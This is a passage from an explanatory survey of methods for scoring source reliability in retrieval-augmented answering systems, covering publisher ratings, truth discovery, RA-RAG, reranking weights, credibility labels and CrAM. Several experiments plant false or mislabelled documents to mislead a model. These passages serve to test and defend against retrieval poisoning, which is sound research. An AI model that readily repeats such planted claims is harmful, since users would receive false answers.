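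Other programs combine several signals. *MediaRank* (2019) ranked news sources by signals that included political bias, advertising and social media bots, and compared the result with 35 expert rankings. The rank correlation was statistically significant for 24 of them, and the average of 0.69 covers only those 24.

A developer can also train a program on sites that people have already rated. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* does this for news sites shared on Telegram, using the merged ratings as labels. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) applies the idea to article text. Rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is impractical, so the researchers gave each article its website's score.

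Such a program learns what articles on highly rated sites look like, so it would probably give a good score to a false story written in the style of a news agency. It also learns any bias in the human ratings and applies it to sites the raters never saw.

### Scores from a language model

A language model can rate each retrieved document directly. This method needs no list of publishers, so it can score a page published an hour ago. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), a model gives every document a credibility score from 0 to 10. One example concerns a handshake deal with Walt Disney that let the University of Oregon base its mascot on Donald Duck. The model receives two passages from Wikipedia and a false document claiming the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

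The model has to judge the document from its wording, from the other documents or from what it learned in training. That training may not help, since the system searches largely because the model may not know the answer. Hwang and colleagues raise this objection to methods that check retrieved documents against the model's own knowledge. On an unfamiliar subject, the model may have little except tone to judge by. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard and MBFC, and found that the models associated credibility with particular linguistic features.

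Models can also rate a site without reading it. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 only the web addresses of news sites, had it place each site on a seven-step scale from far left to far right, and compared the results with MBFC's ratings. The paper recommends using such labels only to complement human judgment. A model that can rate a site's politics from its address must have learned about the site in training, quite possibly from MBFC's own pages. If so, the model is partly repeating MBFC's ratings, and a system that treated the two as separate evidence would count the same opinion twice.

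### Written background checks

Readers can't tell from a single score why a source received it. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) therefore proposed that a language model write a short profile of each publisher, covering its owners, funding, political leaning and record with fact-checkers. A person can read the profile, or a model can use it to decide how far to trust an article.

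In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) tested this method on 200 news outlets, for which they had collected 21,921 web documents. The model first wrote a profile of each outlet from its training alone. A search then found documents on topics such as the outlet's history and funding, and a second program extracted the relevant passages. The model revised the profile after each passage and was instructed not to delete anything.

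The researchers checked the results against MBFC's own written profiles. With the documents, the eight models they tested reproduced 24.6% to 29.9% of the facts in those profiles and got 5.5% to 10.4% wrong. The largest gain from the documents was 3 percentage points, and one model did slightly worse with them, even though the collection included pages that MBFC had cited. Most of the models were small or already old when the paper appeared, so current ones might do better.

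Two of the researchers also read 108 profiles and rated each from 0 to 3 for how much a reader could learn from it about the outlet's credibility. Of the 34 local outlets in the sample, 71% scored 1 or less. One model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun*, a Tennessee newspaper, failing a fact-check, which may only mean that nobody has checked it. A system that raised a source's score for this would favour obscure publishers over large ones that fact-checkers watch closely.

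The instruction to keep everything also caused errors. One profile of a Boston television station reported no notable failed fact-checks but later added that the station had been cited for distorting facts. Nichols and colleagues suggest telling the model to remove statements that new evidence contradicts.

### User feedback

A system can also learn from how its answers turn out. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, give every source a starting score of 10. When a user marks an answer as right or wrong, the system updates the score *R* of each source behind it:

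*R* ← *R* + *f*(*d*) if the answer is correct,

*R* ← *R* − *f*(*d*) if the answer is incorrect.

Here *f*(*d*) measures how much document *d* contributed to the answer. One way to calculate it is to have the model answer from different selections of the document's sentences and measure how much each sentence changes the answer. If the answer uses none of the documents, *R* stays the same. The system stores the scores on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that no single operator can secretly alter them.

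The researchers tested the method on six simulated sources, ranging from clean to completely polluted. In one version, all six covered the same material, and random words replaced correct answers in the polluted text. After 500 warm-up questions, the smaller of two models answered 42.7% of questions correctly, compared with 30.6% without source scores and 44.2% with entirely clean documents.

In another version, each source held different documents, and the same model improved only from 28.7% to 30.6%. The most reliable source often had no relevant documents, but its high score still moved its documents up the ranking. Real collections usually resemble this version, since a medical journal and a phone forum cover different things.

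The simulation also had known answers to check against, whereas real users often can't tell whether an answer is right. Someone who asks whether antibiotics shorten a cold may approve the answer they hoped for. Because *R* is a running total, a source can also score higher just by being used more often. If *f*(*d*) is always 1, a source behind 1,000 answers, 600 of them right, gains 200 points, while a source behind 50 answers, 49 of them right, gains only 48. Dividing the total by the number of answers would fix this.

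### Agreement among sources: truth discovery and Knowledge-Based Trust

Scoring sources by how well they agree with each other has the advantage of needing neither raters nor users. If many sources answer the same questions, a program can compare the answers and infer which sources are usually right. The field that studies this, truth discovery, took its name from a 2007 paper by Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, whose program was called TruthFinder.

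A simple majority vote treats all sources as equally good. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest. The most common answer was 29,035 feet, although the accepted figure at the time was 29,029 feet, which Wikipedia gave. Giving more weight to better sources could have produced the right answer, but identifying those sources would have required knowing the right answers already.

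Truth discovery handles this circularity by repetition. The program starts with a guess about the sources, usually that they are all equally reliable, and uses it to pick the most likely answers. It then scores each source against those answers, picks the answers again using the new scores, and repeats until the results barely change. Most methods assume that a source is equally reliable on every question and that sources don't copy from one another. Some treat a website as a separate source for each subject, so that its reliability can vary between subjects.

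In 2015 Google researchers applied the idea to a large part of the web. For *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from web pages. Each site started with a default accuracy of 0.8. The method calculated how likely each fact was to be true, given which sites stated it, and then set each site's accuracy to the average probability of its facts. This produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

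The main technical advance was separating a site's mistakes from those of the extraction programs, which were far more common. If a program extracted "Kenya" from a page that gave Obama's nationality as American, a simpler method would lower the page's score. The new method compared what several programs had extracted from the same page and could attribute the error to the program.

Dong and colleagues then examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method had found good sites that link scores would miss. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, for example that the language of a Hindi film is Hindi, and none failed because its facts were false. A site can therefore earn a high score with easy facts that reveal little about its reliability on hard ones. The method also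 depends on facts that fit the three-part format, which suits birthplaces much better than claims about whether a drug works.

### RA-RAG

Hwang and colleagues brought truth discovery to answering systems with Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), which they presented in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. A language model answers test questions from one source's documents at a time, so the sources can be full documents instead of tables of facts. The test questions come from claims in the documents, such as "What causes COVID-19?" for the passage about 5G networks. The scoring then works as follows:

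1. Give each of the *N* sources a weight *v* of 1.
2. For each test question, group answers that mean the same thing and add up the weights behind each group. The group with the highest total wins.
3. Calculate each source's estimated reliability *w*, which is the number of times it matched the winner divided by the number of questions it answered.
4. Set the source's new weight to *v* = *Nw* − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

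When a source has no relevant documents, the model should answer "I don't know", which doesn't count against the source. But models also answer from what they learned in training, which can unfairly raise a source's score. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 26% of questions correctly when given irrelevant documents. RA-RAG therefore checks whether the documents support each answer and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", which reduced the share to about 4%.

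The researchers tested RA-RAG on simulated sources, using 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to measure accuracy. Each source had a 60% chance of covering any given question. In one setting, source reliability varied around an average of 0.6, and RA-RAG beat the practical alternatives with four to nine sources. In a harsher setting, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy with the Llama model in that setting on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

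| Sources that were right only 10% of the time | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 of 9 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With seven bad sources, the accuracy of Robust RAG, an earlier defence that assumes most retrieved passages are correct, fell to 20.1%, below the 25.3% the model got without any documents. RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, so its reliability estimates were evidently good.

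A method based on agreement works in the simulation even when seven of nine sources are nearly always wrong, because the bad sources usually give different wrong answers. Each question had nine possible wrong answers, and a source that was wrong picked one at random. With seven bad sources, an average question gets about 1.5 votes for the correct answer and 3.9 for wrong ones, but the wrong votes are spread over nine answers, or about 0.4 each. Good sources therefore match one another much more often than bad ones do, and the method can detect that. If the bad sources had all made the same mistakes, the wrong answer would have led by more than two to one.

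The test on real sources was much smaller, covering two politicians and one breaking-news account on X. RA-RAG turned each of their claims into a yes-or-no question, and a model answered it using the top 20 results on Google News. The researchers compared the results for the politicians with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and did their own fact-checking of the X posts.

| Source | Claims | Share actually true | RA-RAG's estimate |
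|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| X account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

The estimates are close and rank the three sources correctly, but three sources are too few to show how well the method works in general. News about the politicians' claims was plentiful and may well have included the fact-checkers' own verdicts, which would make the task easier. The model judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly, but only 80% of the X account's more recent ones. The scores also apply only to the claims in the sample. Fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful statements, so Politician A's score of 0.165 is not the share of all their statements that are true. Hwang and colleagues add that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare, and that a reliable account can suddenly become unreliable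 if someone hacks it.

### A vote among four sources

With four sources, the formula *v* = *Nw* − 1 becomes *v* = 4*w* − 1. A source with *w* = 0.9 has a weight of 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6. A source with *w* = 0.25, which is how often a guess among four answers would be right, has a weight of 0. If *w* is below 0.25, the weight is negative and the source's support counts against an answer.

Suppose a medical reference work with *w* = 0.9, and so a weight of 2.6, gives one answer and three health blogs agree on another. If each blog has *w* = 0.5, its weight is 1.0, and the blogs' answer wins by 3.0 to 2.6. If each has *w* = 0.4, its weight is 0.6, and the blogs' answer loses by 1.8 to 2.6. The two answers tie when each blog's *w* is just under 0.47.

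Under the probability model behind Knowledge-Based Trust, the first of these votes is a tie if there are three possible wrong answers. The model assumes that a source gives the true answer with probability *w* and otherwise picks one of *n* wrong answers at random. Each source then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *nw*/(1 − *w*). The reference work contributes a factor of 3 × 0.9/0.1 = 27. Each blog with *w* = 0.5 contributes a factor of 3, and the three blogs together contribute 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the two answers are equally likely. With *w* = 0.4, the blogs' combined factor is only 8, and the reference work's answer is more than three times as likely. RA-RAG's simpler formula also favours the reference work in the second case, but it favours the blogs in the first.

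The formula also depends on how many sources are in the system, including those that can't answer the question. If the system adds five sources that answer "I don't know", *N* rises to 9. The reference work's weight becomes 7.1, and the three blogs with *w* = 0.4 now have 2.6 each, or 7.8 in total. The blogs now outweigh the reference work, although no new evidence has been added. Hwang and colleagues note that *N* can be capped when there are many sources, and a developer who uses the formula should probably cap it.

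All of this arithmetic treats the blogs as independent. If two of them copied the third, the three should count as one source, and the reference work would easily outweigh them in both cases.

### When most sources share an error

Agreement can also produce scores that are the reverse of the truth. For example, four sources might answer ten test questions. All of them answer four questions correctly, but on the other six, A, B and C repeat the same outdated claim and only D is right. D's true reliability is 1.0, and the other three sources' is 0.4.

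RA-RAG starts with equal weights, so A, B and C win all ten votes. They each get *w* = 1.0 and a weight of 3.0. D matches the winning answer only four times, so it gets *w* = 0.4 and a weight of 0.6. In the next round, A, B and C win the disputed questions by 9.0 to 0.6. Nothing changes after that, and the program stops with D, the best source, ranked last. More rounds cannot help, because the program never compares its answers with anything outside the four sources.

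For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected departure times, arrival times and gates from 38 flight-information sites and checked them against the airlines' own data. A majority vote among the sites was right 86.4% of the time. Of 15 more advanced methods that estimated each site's reliability, 11 did worse. Groups of sites that shared the same bad data agreed with one another so often that the methods rated them as accurate.

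A few trusted answers, or anchors, can break the circle. Suppose an expert has checked five of the ten questions in the example, including three disputed ones. A, B and C each get two of the five right, so *w* is 0.4 for each and their weights add up to 1.8. D gets all five right and has a weight of 3.0, enough to outvote them on the three disputed questions that the expert didn't check.

Anchors don't always correct the vote, though. If A, B and C had been right on three of the five anchors, each would have had a weight of 1.4, and their combined 4.2 would still have outvoted D on every remaining dispute. The vote would count each shared error three times, even though the scores were correct.

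Results on the flight data suggest that anchors could help. When Li, Dong and colleagues gave the methods each site's measured accuracy instead of having them estimate it, all 15 beat the majority vote, and TruthFinder rose from 79.3% to 95.7%. This is close to a best case, because the researchers measured the sites' accuracy against the same airline data they used to mark the results. Dong and colleagues set each site's starting accuracy by comparing its facts with Freebase, a public database, instead of assuming 0.8. This cut the average squared error in their main method's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054, although Freebase also supplied many of the answers for that test. According to the survey by Li, Gao and colleagues, even a few known answers can improve the results.

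Anchors can be trusted sources as well as trusted answers. *MedTruth* (2018), a method for medical data, uses sources known to be good to help estimate the reliability of the rest. Someone has to choose either kind of anchor, so the objections about raters' political and cultural bias apply here too. Those objections are easier to answer when each anchor is a specific fact anyone can check than when it is an overall judgment of a publisher.

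There have to be enough anchors, and they have to cover the kind of question the system will be used for. If a hospital's pharmacists verified 50 answers about drug doses, a source that got 40 right would have an estimated reliability of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That would be enough to distinguish it from a source that got 20 right, but not from one that got 43.

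## Using reliability weights in ranking and in writing the answer

An answering system can use reliability scores in four ways. It can exclude low-scoring sources, rerank passages so that reliable ones come first, label each passage with its reliability, or scale the model's attention to each passage. Exclusion and reranking determine which passages the model receives, while labels and attention scaling affect how it uses them.

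### Excluding low-rated sources

A developer can exclude unreliable sources by setting a cutoff score, and the system drops every passage that falls below it. A hospital service that excludes forums can be sure its search will never pass a forum post to the model, which the other methods can't guarantee. However, a wrong score does more damage, because the model can't use a passage it never receives. An answer about a new phone's battery fault would leave out the owners' posts, which are the best evidence available in the first week.

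Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, compared discarding less credible documents with labelling them on seven question sets. With ChatGPT, labelling produced more correct answers on six of the seven. The exception was a set of 321 time-sensitive questions, for which many of the retrieved documents were irrelevant or out of date. ChatGPT answered 76.9% of these correctly when the system discarded low-rated documents and 67.3% when it labelled them, and six other models showed the same pattern. An outdated document rarely adds anything once a newer one is available, whereas a document rated low for another reason may still contain part of the answer.

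### Reranking by similarity and reliability

Reranking is less drastic, because a low-rated passage can still reach the model if the search finds nothing better. In July 2026 Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a very simple version, which multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a weight for its source type:

score = similarity × weight

| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
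| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers based these weights on their own assumptions about health information, not on data. To select five documents, the system fetches the 15 most similar ones, multiplies each document's similarity score by its weight and keeps the five with the highest results. It has to fetch more than five because otherwise the weights could change only the order of the documents, not which ones are selected.

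They tested the method on the same ten questions and 120 health documents, including the ten planted ones, that they had used for ordinary similarity search. Precision, the share of the top five documents that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that was misleading fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 1.6 to 1.4 documents per question. It fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two.

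Precision probably rose because most of the on-topic documents in this collection came from highly weighted source types. The researchers counted a document as relevant if it was on the right topic, whatever its source, and a source weight contains no information about topic. If the on-topic documents had been forum posts, the same weights would have lowered precision. The experiment stopped at the ranking, so it doesn't show whether a model would have written better answers.

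The weights plausibly explain the two increases in misleading documents. A planted user-generated post has a weight of 0.40, so it can overtake a harmless page with a weight of 0.30 or 0.35, even if that page is somewhat more similar to the question. A planted document also stays in the top five if there are too few trustworthy documents on the subject to push it out, which may well happen in a collection of 120 documents.

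The gap between the highest and lowest weights seems to matter more than the exact values. On four of the questions, ordinary similarity search had a precision of 0.50. Weights with a gap of 0.25 raised this to 0.55. The original weights, with a gap of 0.65, and a wider set, with a gap of 0.89, both raised it to 0.80.

### False source labels

These weights work only if the source types are correct. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested misleading documents with falsely elevated source labels, and found them harder to suppress than correctly labelled ones. An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.24 under its true label. If it is mislabelled as peer-reviewed, it scores 0.76 and outranks a genuine study with a similarity of 0.75, which scores 0.71. Weighting can then give worse results than an unweighted search, because it also lowers the scores of accurate blogs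 and news reports that would have competed with the false page.

A page can get a false source-type label without any hacking. Its publisher can mark it as a journal article in the metadata, some journals will print almost anything for a fee, and many universities host personal pages under their own web addresses. A safer system determines the source type from something the author doesn't control, such as a curated list of journals, and treats a page it can't classify as unknown.

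### When a reliable source is barely relevant

Multiplying similarity by reliability can also give a high rank to a passage that hardly addresses the question, if its source is reliable. A forum post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. A peer-reviewed study with a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 and ranks above it. With these weights, a study outranks a forum post whenever its similarity is more than about 42% of the post's. Someone asking why their new phone shuts down early could get papers on battery chemistry instead of reports from other owners.

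The study can win only if it is among the 15 most similar documents, which limits how irrelevant it can be. In a large index, the 15 nearest passages might have similarities from 0.80 down to 0.72. All would be reasonably relevant, but their similarities would differ so little that the weights would decide most of the ranking, putting any government page above any news report and any news report above any blog.

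The simplest remedy is to set a minimum relevance. If the system drops passages with a similarity below 0.50 before applying the weights, it removes the study and keeps the post. Encoders differ in the scores they give to equally good matches, so a developer has to set the minimum for each encoder by looking at examples.

Pan and colleagues use the lower of two grades instead of multiplying. They grade each document as high, medium or low on relevance and on source reliability, and mark the relevance grade down if the document is too old for the question. The document's credibility is then

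credibility = min(relevance, reliability).

The barely relevant study and the forum post would both rank low, and a news report with medium grades for relevance and reliability would outrank them. This prevents reliability from making up for irrelevance, but it doesn't help the phone owner, whose best evidence still gets a low grade.

Adding the scores gives the developer more control over the balance between relevance and credibility. *ReliableRAG* calculates α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility, where α is between 0 and 1. The study still ranks above the post when α is 0.5 (0.675 to 0.60), but the post ranks higher when α is 0.7 (0.68 to 0.565).

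Weights that depend on the type of question address the phone example most directly. For questions about faults in new products, the system could use 0.90 for users' posts and 0.50 for studies. The post would then score 0.72 and the study 0.20. But if the system treated "Does my new inhaler work?" as a product question, it would rank anecdotes above clinical trials.

### Labels and Credibility-aware Generation

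Labeling keeps every passage in the prompt and marks how far the model should trust each one, for example by putting "low credibility" in front of a forum post. Labels can be used with any model that accepts text, but they help only if the model takes them into account. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence and found that the models relied on recency more consistently than on explicit information about reliability.

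Pan and colleagues found that models paid limited attention to credibility labels, and trained some to use them. They presented the method, Credibility-aware Generation (CAG), at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. They labelled the documents or sentences accompanying examples from seven existing datasets as high, medium or low in credibility. They then gave GPT-3.5 each question with its labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce such explanations from the question and labelled documents alone.

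The training labels were based on a retriever's relevance scores, not on reliability, but the trained models still did better when labels marked false information. In one test of 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, real articles supported the correct option and fake articles written by language models supported a wrong one. The labels took the fakes' low reliability into account. When three quarters of the articles were fake, an ordinary Mistral model with 7 billion parameters answered 20.4% of questions correctly without labels and 31.5% with them. The CAG version of Mistral reached 61.3%.

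Much of that gain may have come from practice at answering from documents rather than from learning to use labels. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, CAG reached 44.2%, while a version trained on the same material without labels reached 38.3% in the paper's main results and 42.7% in its appendix. Instructions can also replace some of the training. ChatGPT rose from 40.8% to 45.0% when prompted to analyse the content and credibility of each document.

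More accurate labels improved results substantially. On three other sets of questions, Pan and colleagues replaced the retriever's labels with perfect ones, which marked only the documents with the necessary evidence as credible. This raised the smaller Llama-based CAG model's average from 46.6% to 61.0%. Finer labels mostly didn't help. In models without CAG training, a ten-point scale gave lower accuracy than the three-level one in 12 of 16 comparisons.

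### Changing the model's attention with CrAM

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), short for Credibility-aware Attention Modification, changes the model's internal calculations instead of its prompt or training. When a language model produces a word, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier word. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 across those words. The version of Llama 3 in the study has 1,024 heads, and most of them have little effect on whether the model repeats a false claim.

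CrAM therefore starts by finding the influential heads:

1. Give the model a question, several good documents and one false document, and record how likely it is to give the false answer.
2. Make one head ignore the false document and record the probability again. The drop measures that head's influence.
3. Repeat this for every head, and average the results over 100 questions.
4. Rank the heads by influence, and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top ones to change.

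For each new question, the system turns the documents' credibility scores into factors between 0 and 1:

factor = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In the chosen heads, it multiplies the attention on each document by that document's factor, then rescales all the attention to total 1 again. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the question, 0.2 to a guideline, 0.2 to a news report and 0.4 to a forum post. If the three documents score 9, 5 and 1, their factors are 1, 0.5 and 0, while the question always has a factor of 1. After rescaling, the question and the guideline get 0.4 each, the news report gets 0.2 and the forum post gets 0.

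This formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a factor of 0, even if the scores are 9, 8 and 7, so the chosen heads ignore a good source merely because the others scored higher. A fixed scale would avoid this.

The researchers tested CrAM on two standard sets of factual questions. For each question, they gave the model four Wikipedia passages and one to three false news-style articles, which GPT-3.5 had written to support the same wrong answer. They tried both perfect credibility scores and scores that GPT-3.5 assigned. The table shows how often Llama 3 answered correctly on one of the sets, TriviaQA, when given one false article.

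| Method | Perfect scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Labels | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Exclusion | – | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

The model answered 55.7% of questions correctly without any documents and 64.3% with four good passages. Adding one false article to those four passages made its accuracy lower than with no documents. With perfect reliability scores, exclusion would leave exactly the four good passages, so CrAM had essentially no advantage over it. CrAM did better when the scores were imperfect and exclusion removed some good passages.

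On the other set, Natural Questions, CrAM with perfect scores did better with the false article (36.9%) than the ordinary model did with only the good passages (33.1%). Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the false articles often mentioned the correct answer to deny it. False pages on the web may not help in this way.

CrAM also beat a 13-billion-parameter CAG model on both sets, with one, two or three false articles. When the researchers changed every head instead of only the selected ones, Llama 3's TriviaQA result fell from 64.4% to 51.5%, but Llama 2's changed by only 0.4 percentage points. The method requires control over the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a model through another firm's service has to rely on exclusion, reranking or labels.

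### Later tests of labels and attention scaling

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (June 2025) applied the same kind of credibility estimate in *CrEst*, both through labels and through attention scaling. On four sets of short-answer questions with three models, labels gave more correct answers than attention scaling in 11 of 12 comparisons. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the labelled version ran the model several times and chose the answer most similar to the rest.

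CrEst scores documents by agreement, giving a document a higher credibility score the closer its vector is to those of the other retrieved documents. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. Contradictory passages can also have similar vectors, so the scores may reflect relevance as much as reliability.

*ReliableRAG* retested labels, exclusion and CrAM in August 2026 on questions that require facts from several documents. It added one false document per question and used three models and three sets of questions. With credibility scores from a language model, CrAM did worse than plain labels in seven of nine comparisons, better in one and the same in one. Labels and exclusion were never more than 0.2 percentage points apart. CrAM tends to hide the lowest-scoring document, which may do more harm on these questions because any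 document could contain a necessary fact.

ReliableRAG's own method scores individual claims, so a document with one false sentence can still contribute its true ones. With Llama 3 on the HotpotQA question set, one version of this method answered 53.4% of questions correctly using perfect scores and 40.3% using scores from a model. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 38.5% with labels, and from 50.8% to 33.4% with CrAM. For all three methods, imperfect scores lowered accuracy by more than the difference between methods, so a developer would probably gain more from better scores than from a more elaborate way of applying them.

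### CONFACT: contradictory pages from real publishers

The CrAM experiments used false documents written by language models. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) instead used real web pages that contradicted each other. Its dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims that fact-checkers had already judged. For each claim, Google's top ten results included both supporting and opposing pages, according to GPT-4. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Emmanuel Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported this, while the BBC quoted Pogba calling such reports "total fake".

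The researchers tried three ways of using MBFC's ratings of publishers: removing low-rated publishers, adding a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score before ranking, and giving the model a written description of the publisher with each paragraph. The table shows accuracy, then macro F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
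| No source information | 71.4% / 66.1% | 77.6% / 70.8% |
| Exclusion | 71.5% / 66.3% | 77.7% / 71.0% |
| Weighted ranking | 67.8% / 62.8% | 75.1% / 67.8% |
| Source descriptions | 73.2% / 68.0% | 79.9% / 73.1% |

Accuracy alone is misleading here because 486 of the 611 claims are false. A system that always answered "No" would be right 79.5% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 44.3%. A simple majority vote among the retrieved paragraphs scored almost the same on both measures.

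Source descriptions helped by about two percentage points, exclusion changed almost nothing, and weighted ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that weighted ranking did worse because the most credible publishers don't always have the most relevant evidence, as with the barely relevant study above, and because reducing a written description to a number loses information.

MBFC doesn't cover every publisher, so the researchers also had a model write the missing descriptions, but this didn't clearly improve the results. Four researchers judged 20 of the claims themselves and were right about half the time, with or without source descriptions. That sample is too small to show whether the descriptions help people.

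### Picking a side, showing both or declining to answer

Even with accurate weights, a developer has to decide what the system should do when sources disagree. A weighted vote such as RA-RAG's picks one answer, but the system could also present both sides or decline to answer. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. Expert annotators examined Google results for 458 questions and sorted the questions into five groups.

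| Relation between the sources | Questions | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Answer directly |
| They give different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Present the different views neutrally |
| Some are out of date | 62 | Use the newest information |
| Some contain misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false sources |

The researchers selected questions likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches. But only five cases involved misinformation, the problem CrAM was built to solve. The researchers think search engines had already removed or demoted most of the false pages.

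The system should choose one answer when only one is correct and it has good grounds for the choice. Reliability weights provide those grounds when a source is wrong, but they can mislead when a source is just out of date. For example, three pages listed the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage as 35, 37 and 38. The newest page may have the best number even if its publisher has the lowest reliability score, so the system should compare dates before it compares reliability.

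Presenting both sides is better when informed people disagree, but models often fail to do so. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably to only 36.2% of the questions with conflicting opinions or findings. It tended to give one view or to favour one heavily. The figure rose to 73.3% when the model first identified the type of conflict and then received its own classification along with the question. On questions where the sources agreed, the same method slightly reduced the share of suitable responses, from 78.4% to 74.7%.

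Instructing a model to be balanced may not be enough. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) split answers to 100 controversial questions into separate claims and checked each claim against every retrieved document. In answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, 51.3% of claims were supported by at least one document and contradicted by another. The strongest instruction to be balanced lowered this only to 50.2%. The measure counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document backs only part of it, so a sentence that fairly describes both sides shouldn't count as contradicted.

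Presenting opposing views as equals can also mislead the reader, as it would if nine clinical guidelines said that antibiotics don't shorten a cold and one forum post said they do. Reliability weights can help the system decide which views to include and how to describe their support. Sources disagree even on uncontroversial subjects. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the evidence retrieved for a quarter of unambiguous questions was contradictory.

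Declining to answer makes most sense when equally reliable sources disagree about a fact and a wrong answer could do harm, such as when two current guidelines give different maximum doses of a drug for a child. Models rarely decline unless prompted to. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information and let them choose "Can't be answered". Most usually didn't choose it, although they had too little information to settle the conflict. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

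A developer can instead set a rule outside the model, such as declining to answer unless one answer has at least 70% of the total reliability weight. If the two guidelines have weights of 0.95 and 0.90, the leading answer has 51%, so the system would decline to recommend a dose. It should still tell the user that the guidelines disagree, give both figures with links, and suggest asking a pharmacist.

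## How language models treat source labels without special training

Credibility-aware Generation trains a model to use source labels, and CrAM changes a model's attention, but many developers use models as supplied. Source labels affect these models too. In experiments, the models generally favour official and well-known sources over individuals, but repeating a claim can easily reverse that preference.

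### Invented facts from invented sources

A model that picks the BBC's claim over an unknown blog's may be relying on the source's name, or it may have learned the fact in training. To rule out the second explanation, Schuster, Gautam and Markert made up both the facts and the sources for *Whose Facts Win?*. They took 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, the tables differ only in Sarah Kim's date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other.

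The researchers could label each table with a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a private person. The names were fictional but easy to recognise by type, such as "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and "@AthleticRecess3286". They tested 13 models that anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and made each one choose between the two answers. A model's preference for the source of answer A is the change in that answer's probability when the labels appear:

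preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 52% without labels, and 70% when the table with that date carries the registry's name and the other table carries a social media user's. The preference for the registry is then 18 percentage points. Subtracting the 52% corrects for any difference in how plausible the dates seem without labels. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick an answer by its position.

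All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". The overall ranking put government first and newspapers second, followed by private people and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media users, and rewording the prompt did not change the overall ranking.

The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the effect disappeared, so large numbers alone didn't cause it. This preference is harder to defend than the one for government records, because a large audience is a sign of popularity rather than reliability.

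A developer can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. The researchers also asked each model which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly in the opposite direction to the one it showed when resolving conflicts.

### Two copies of the same claim

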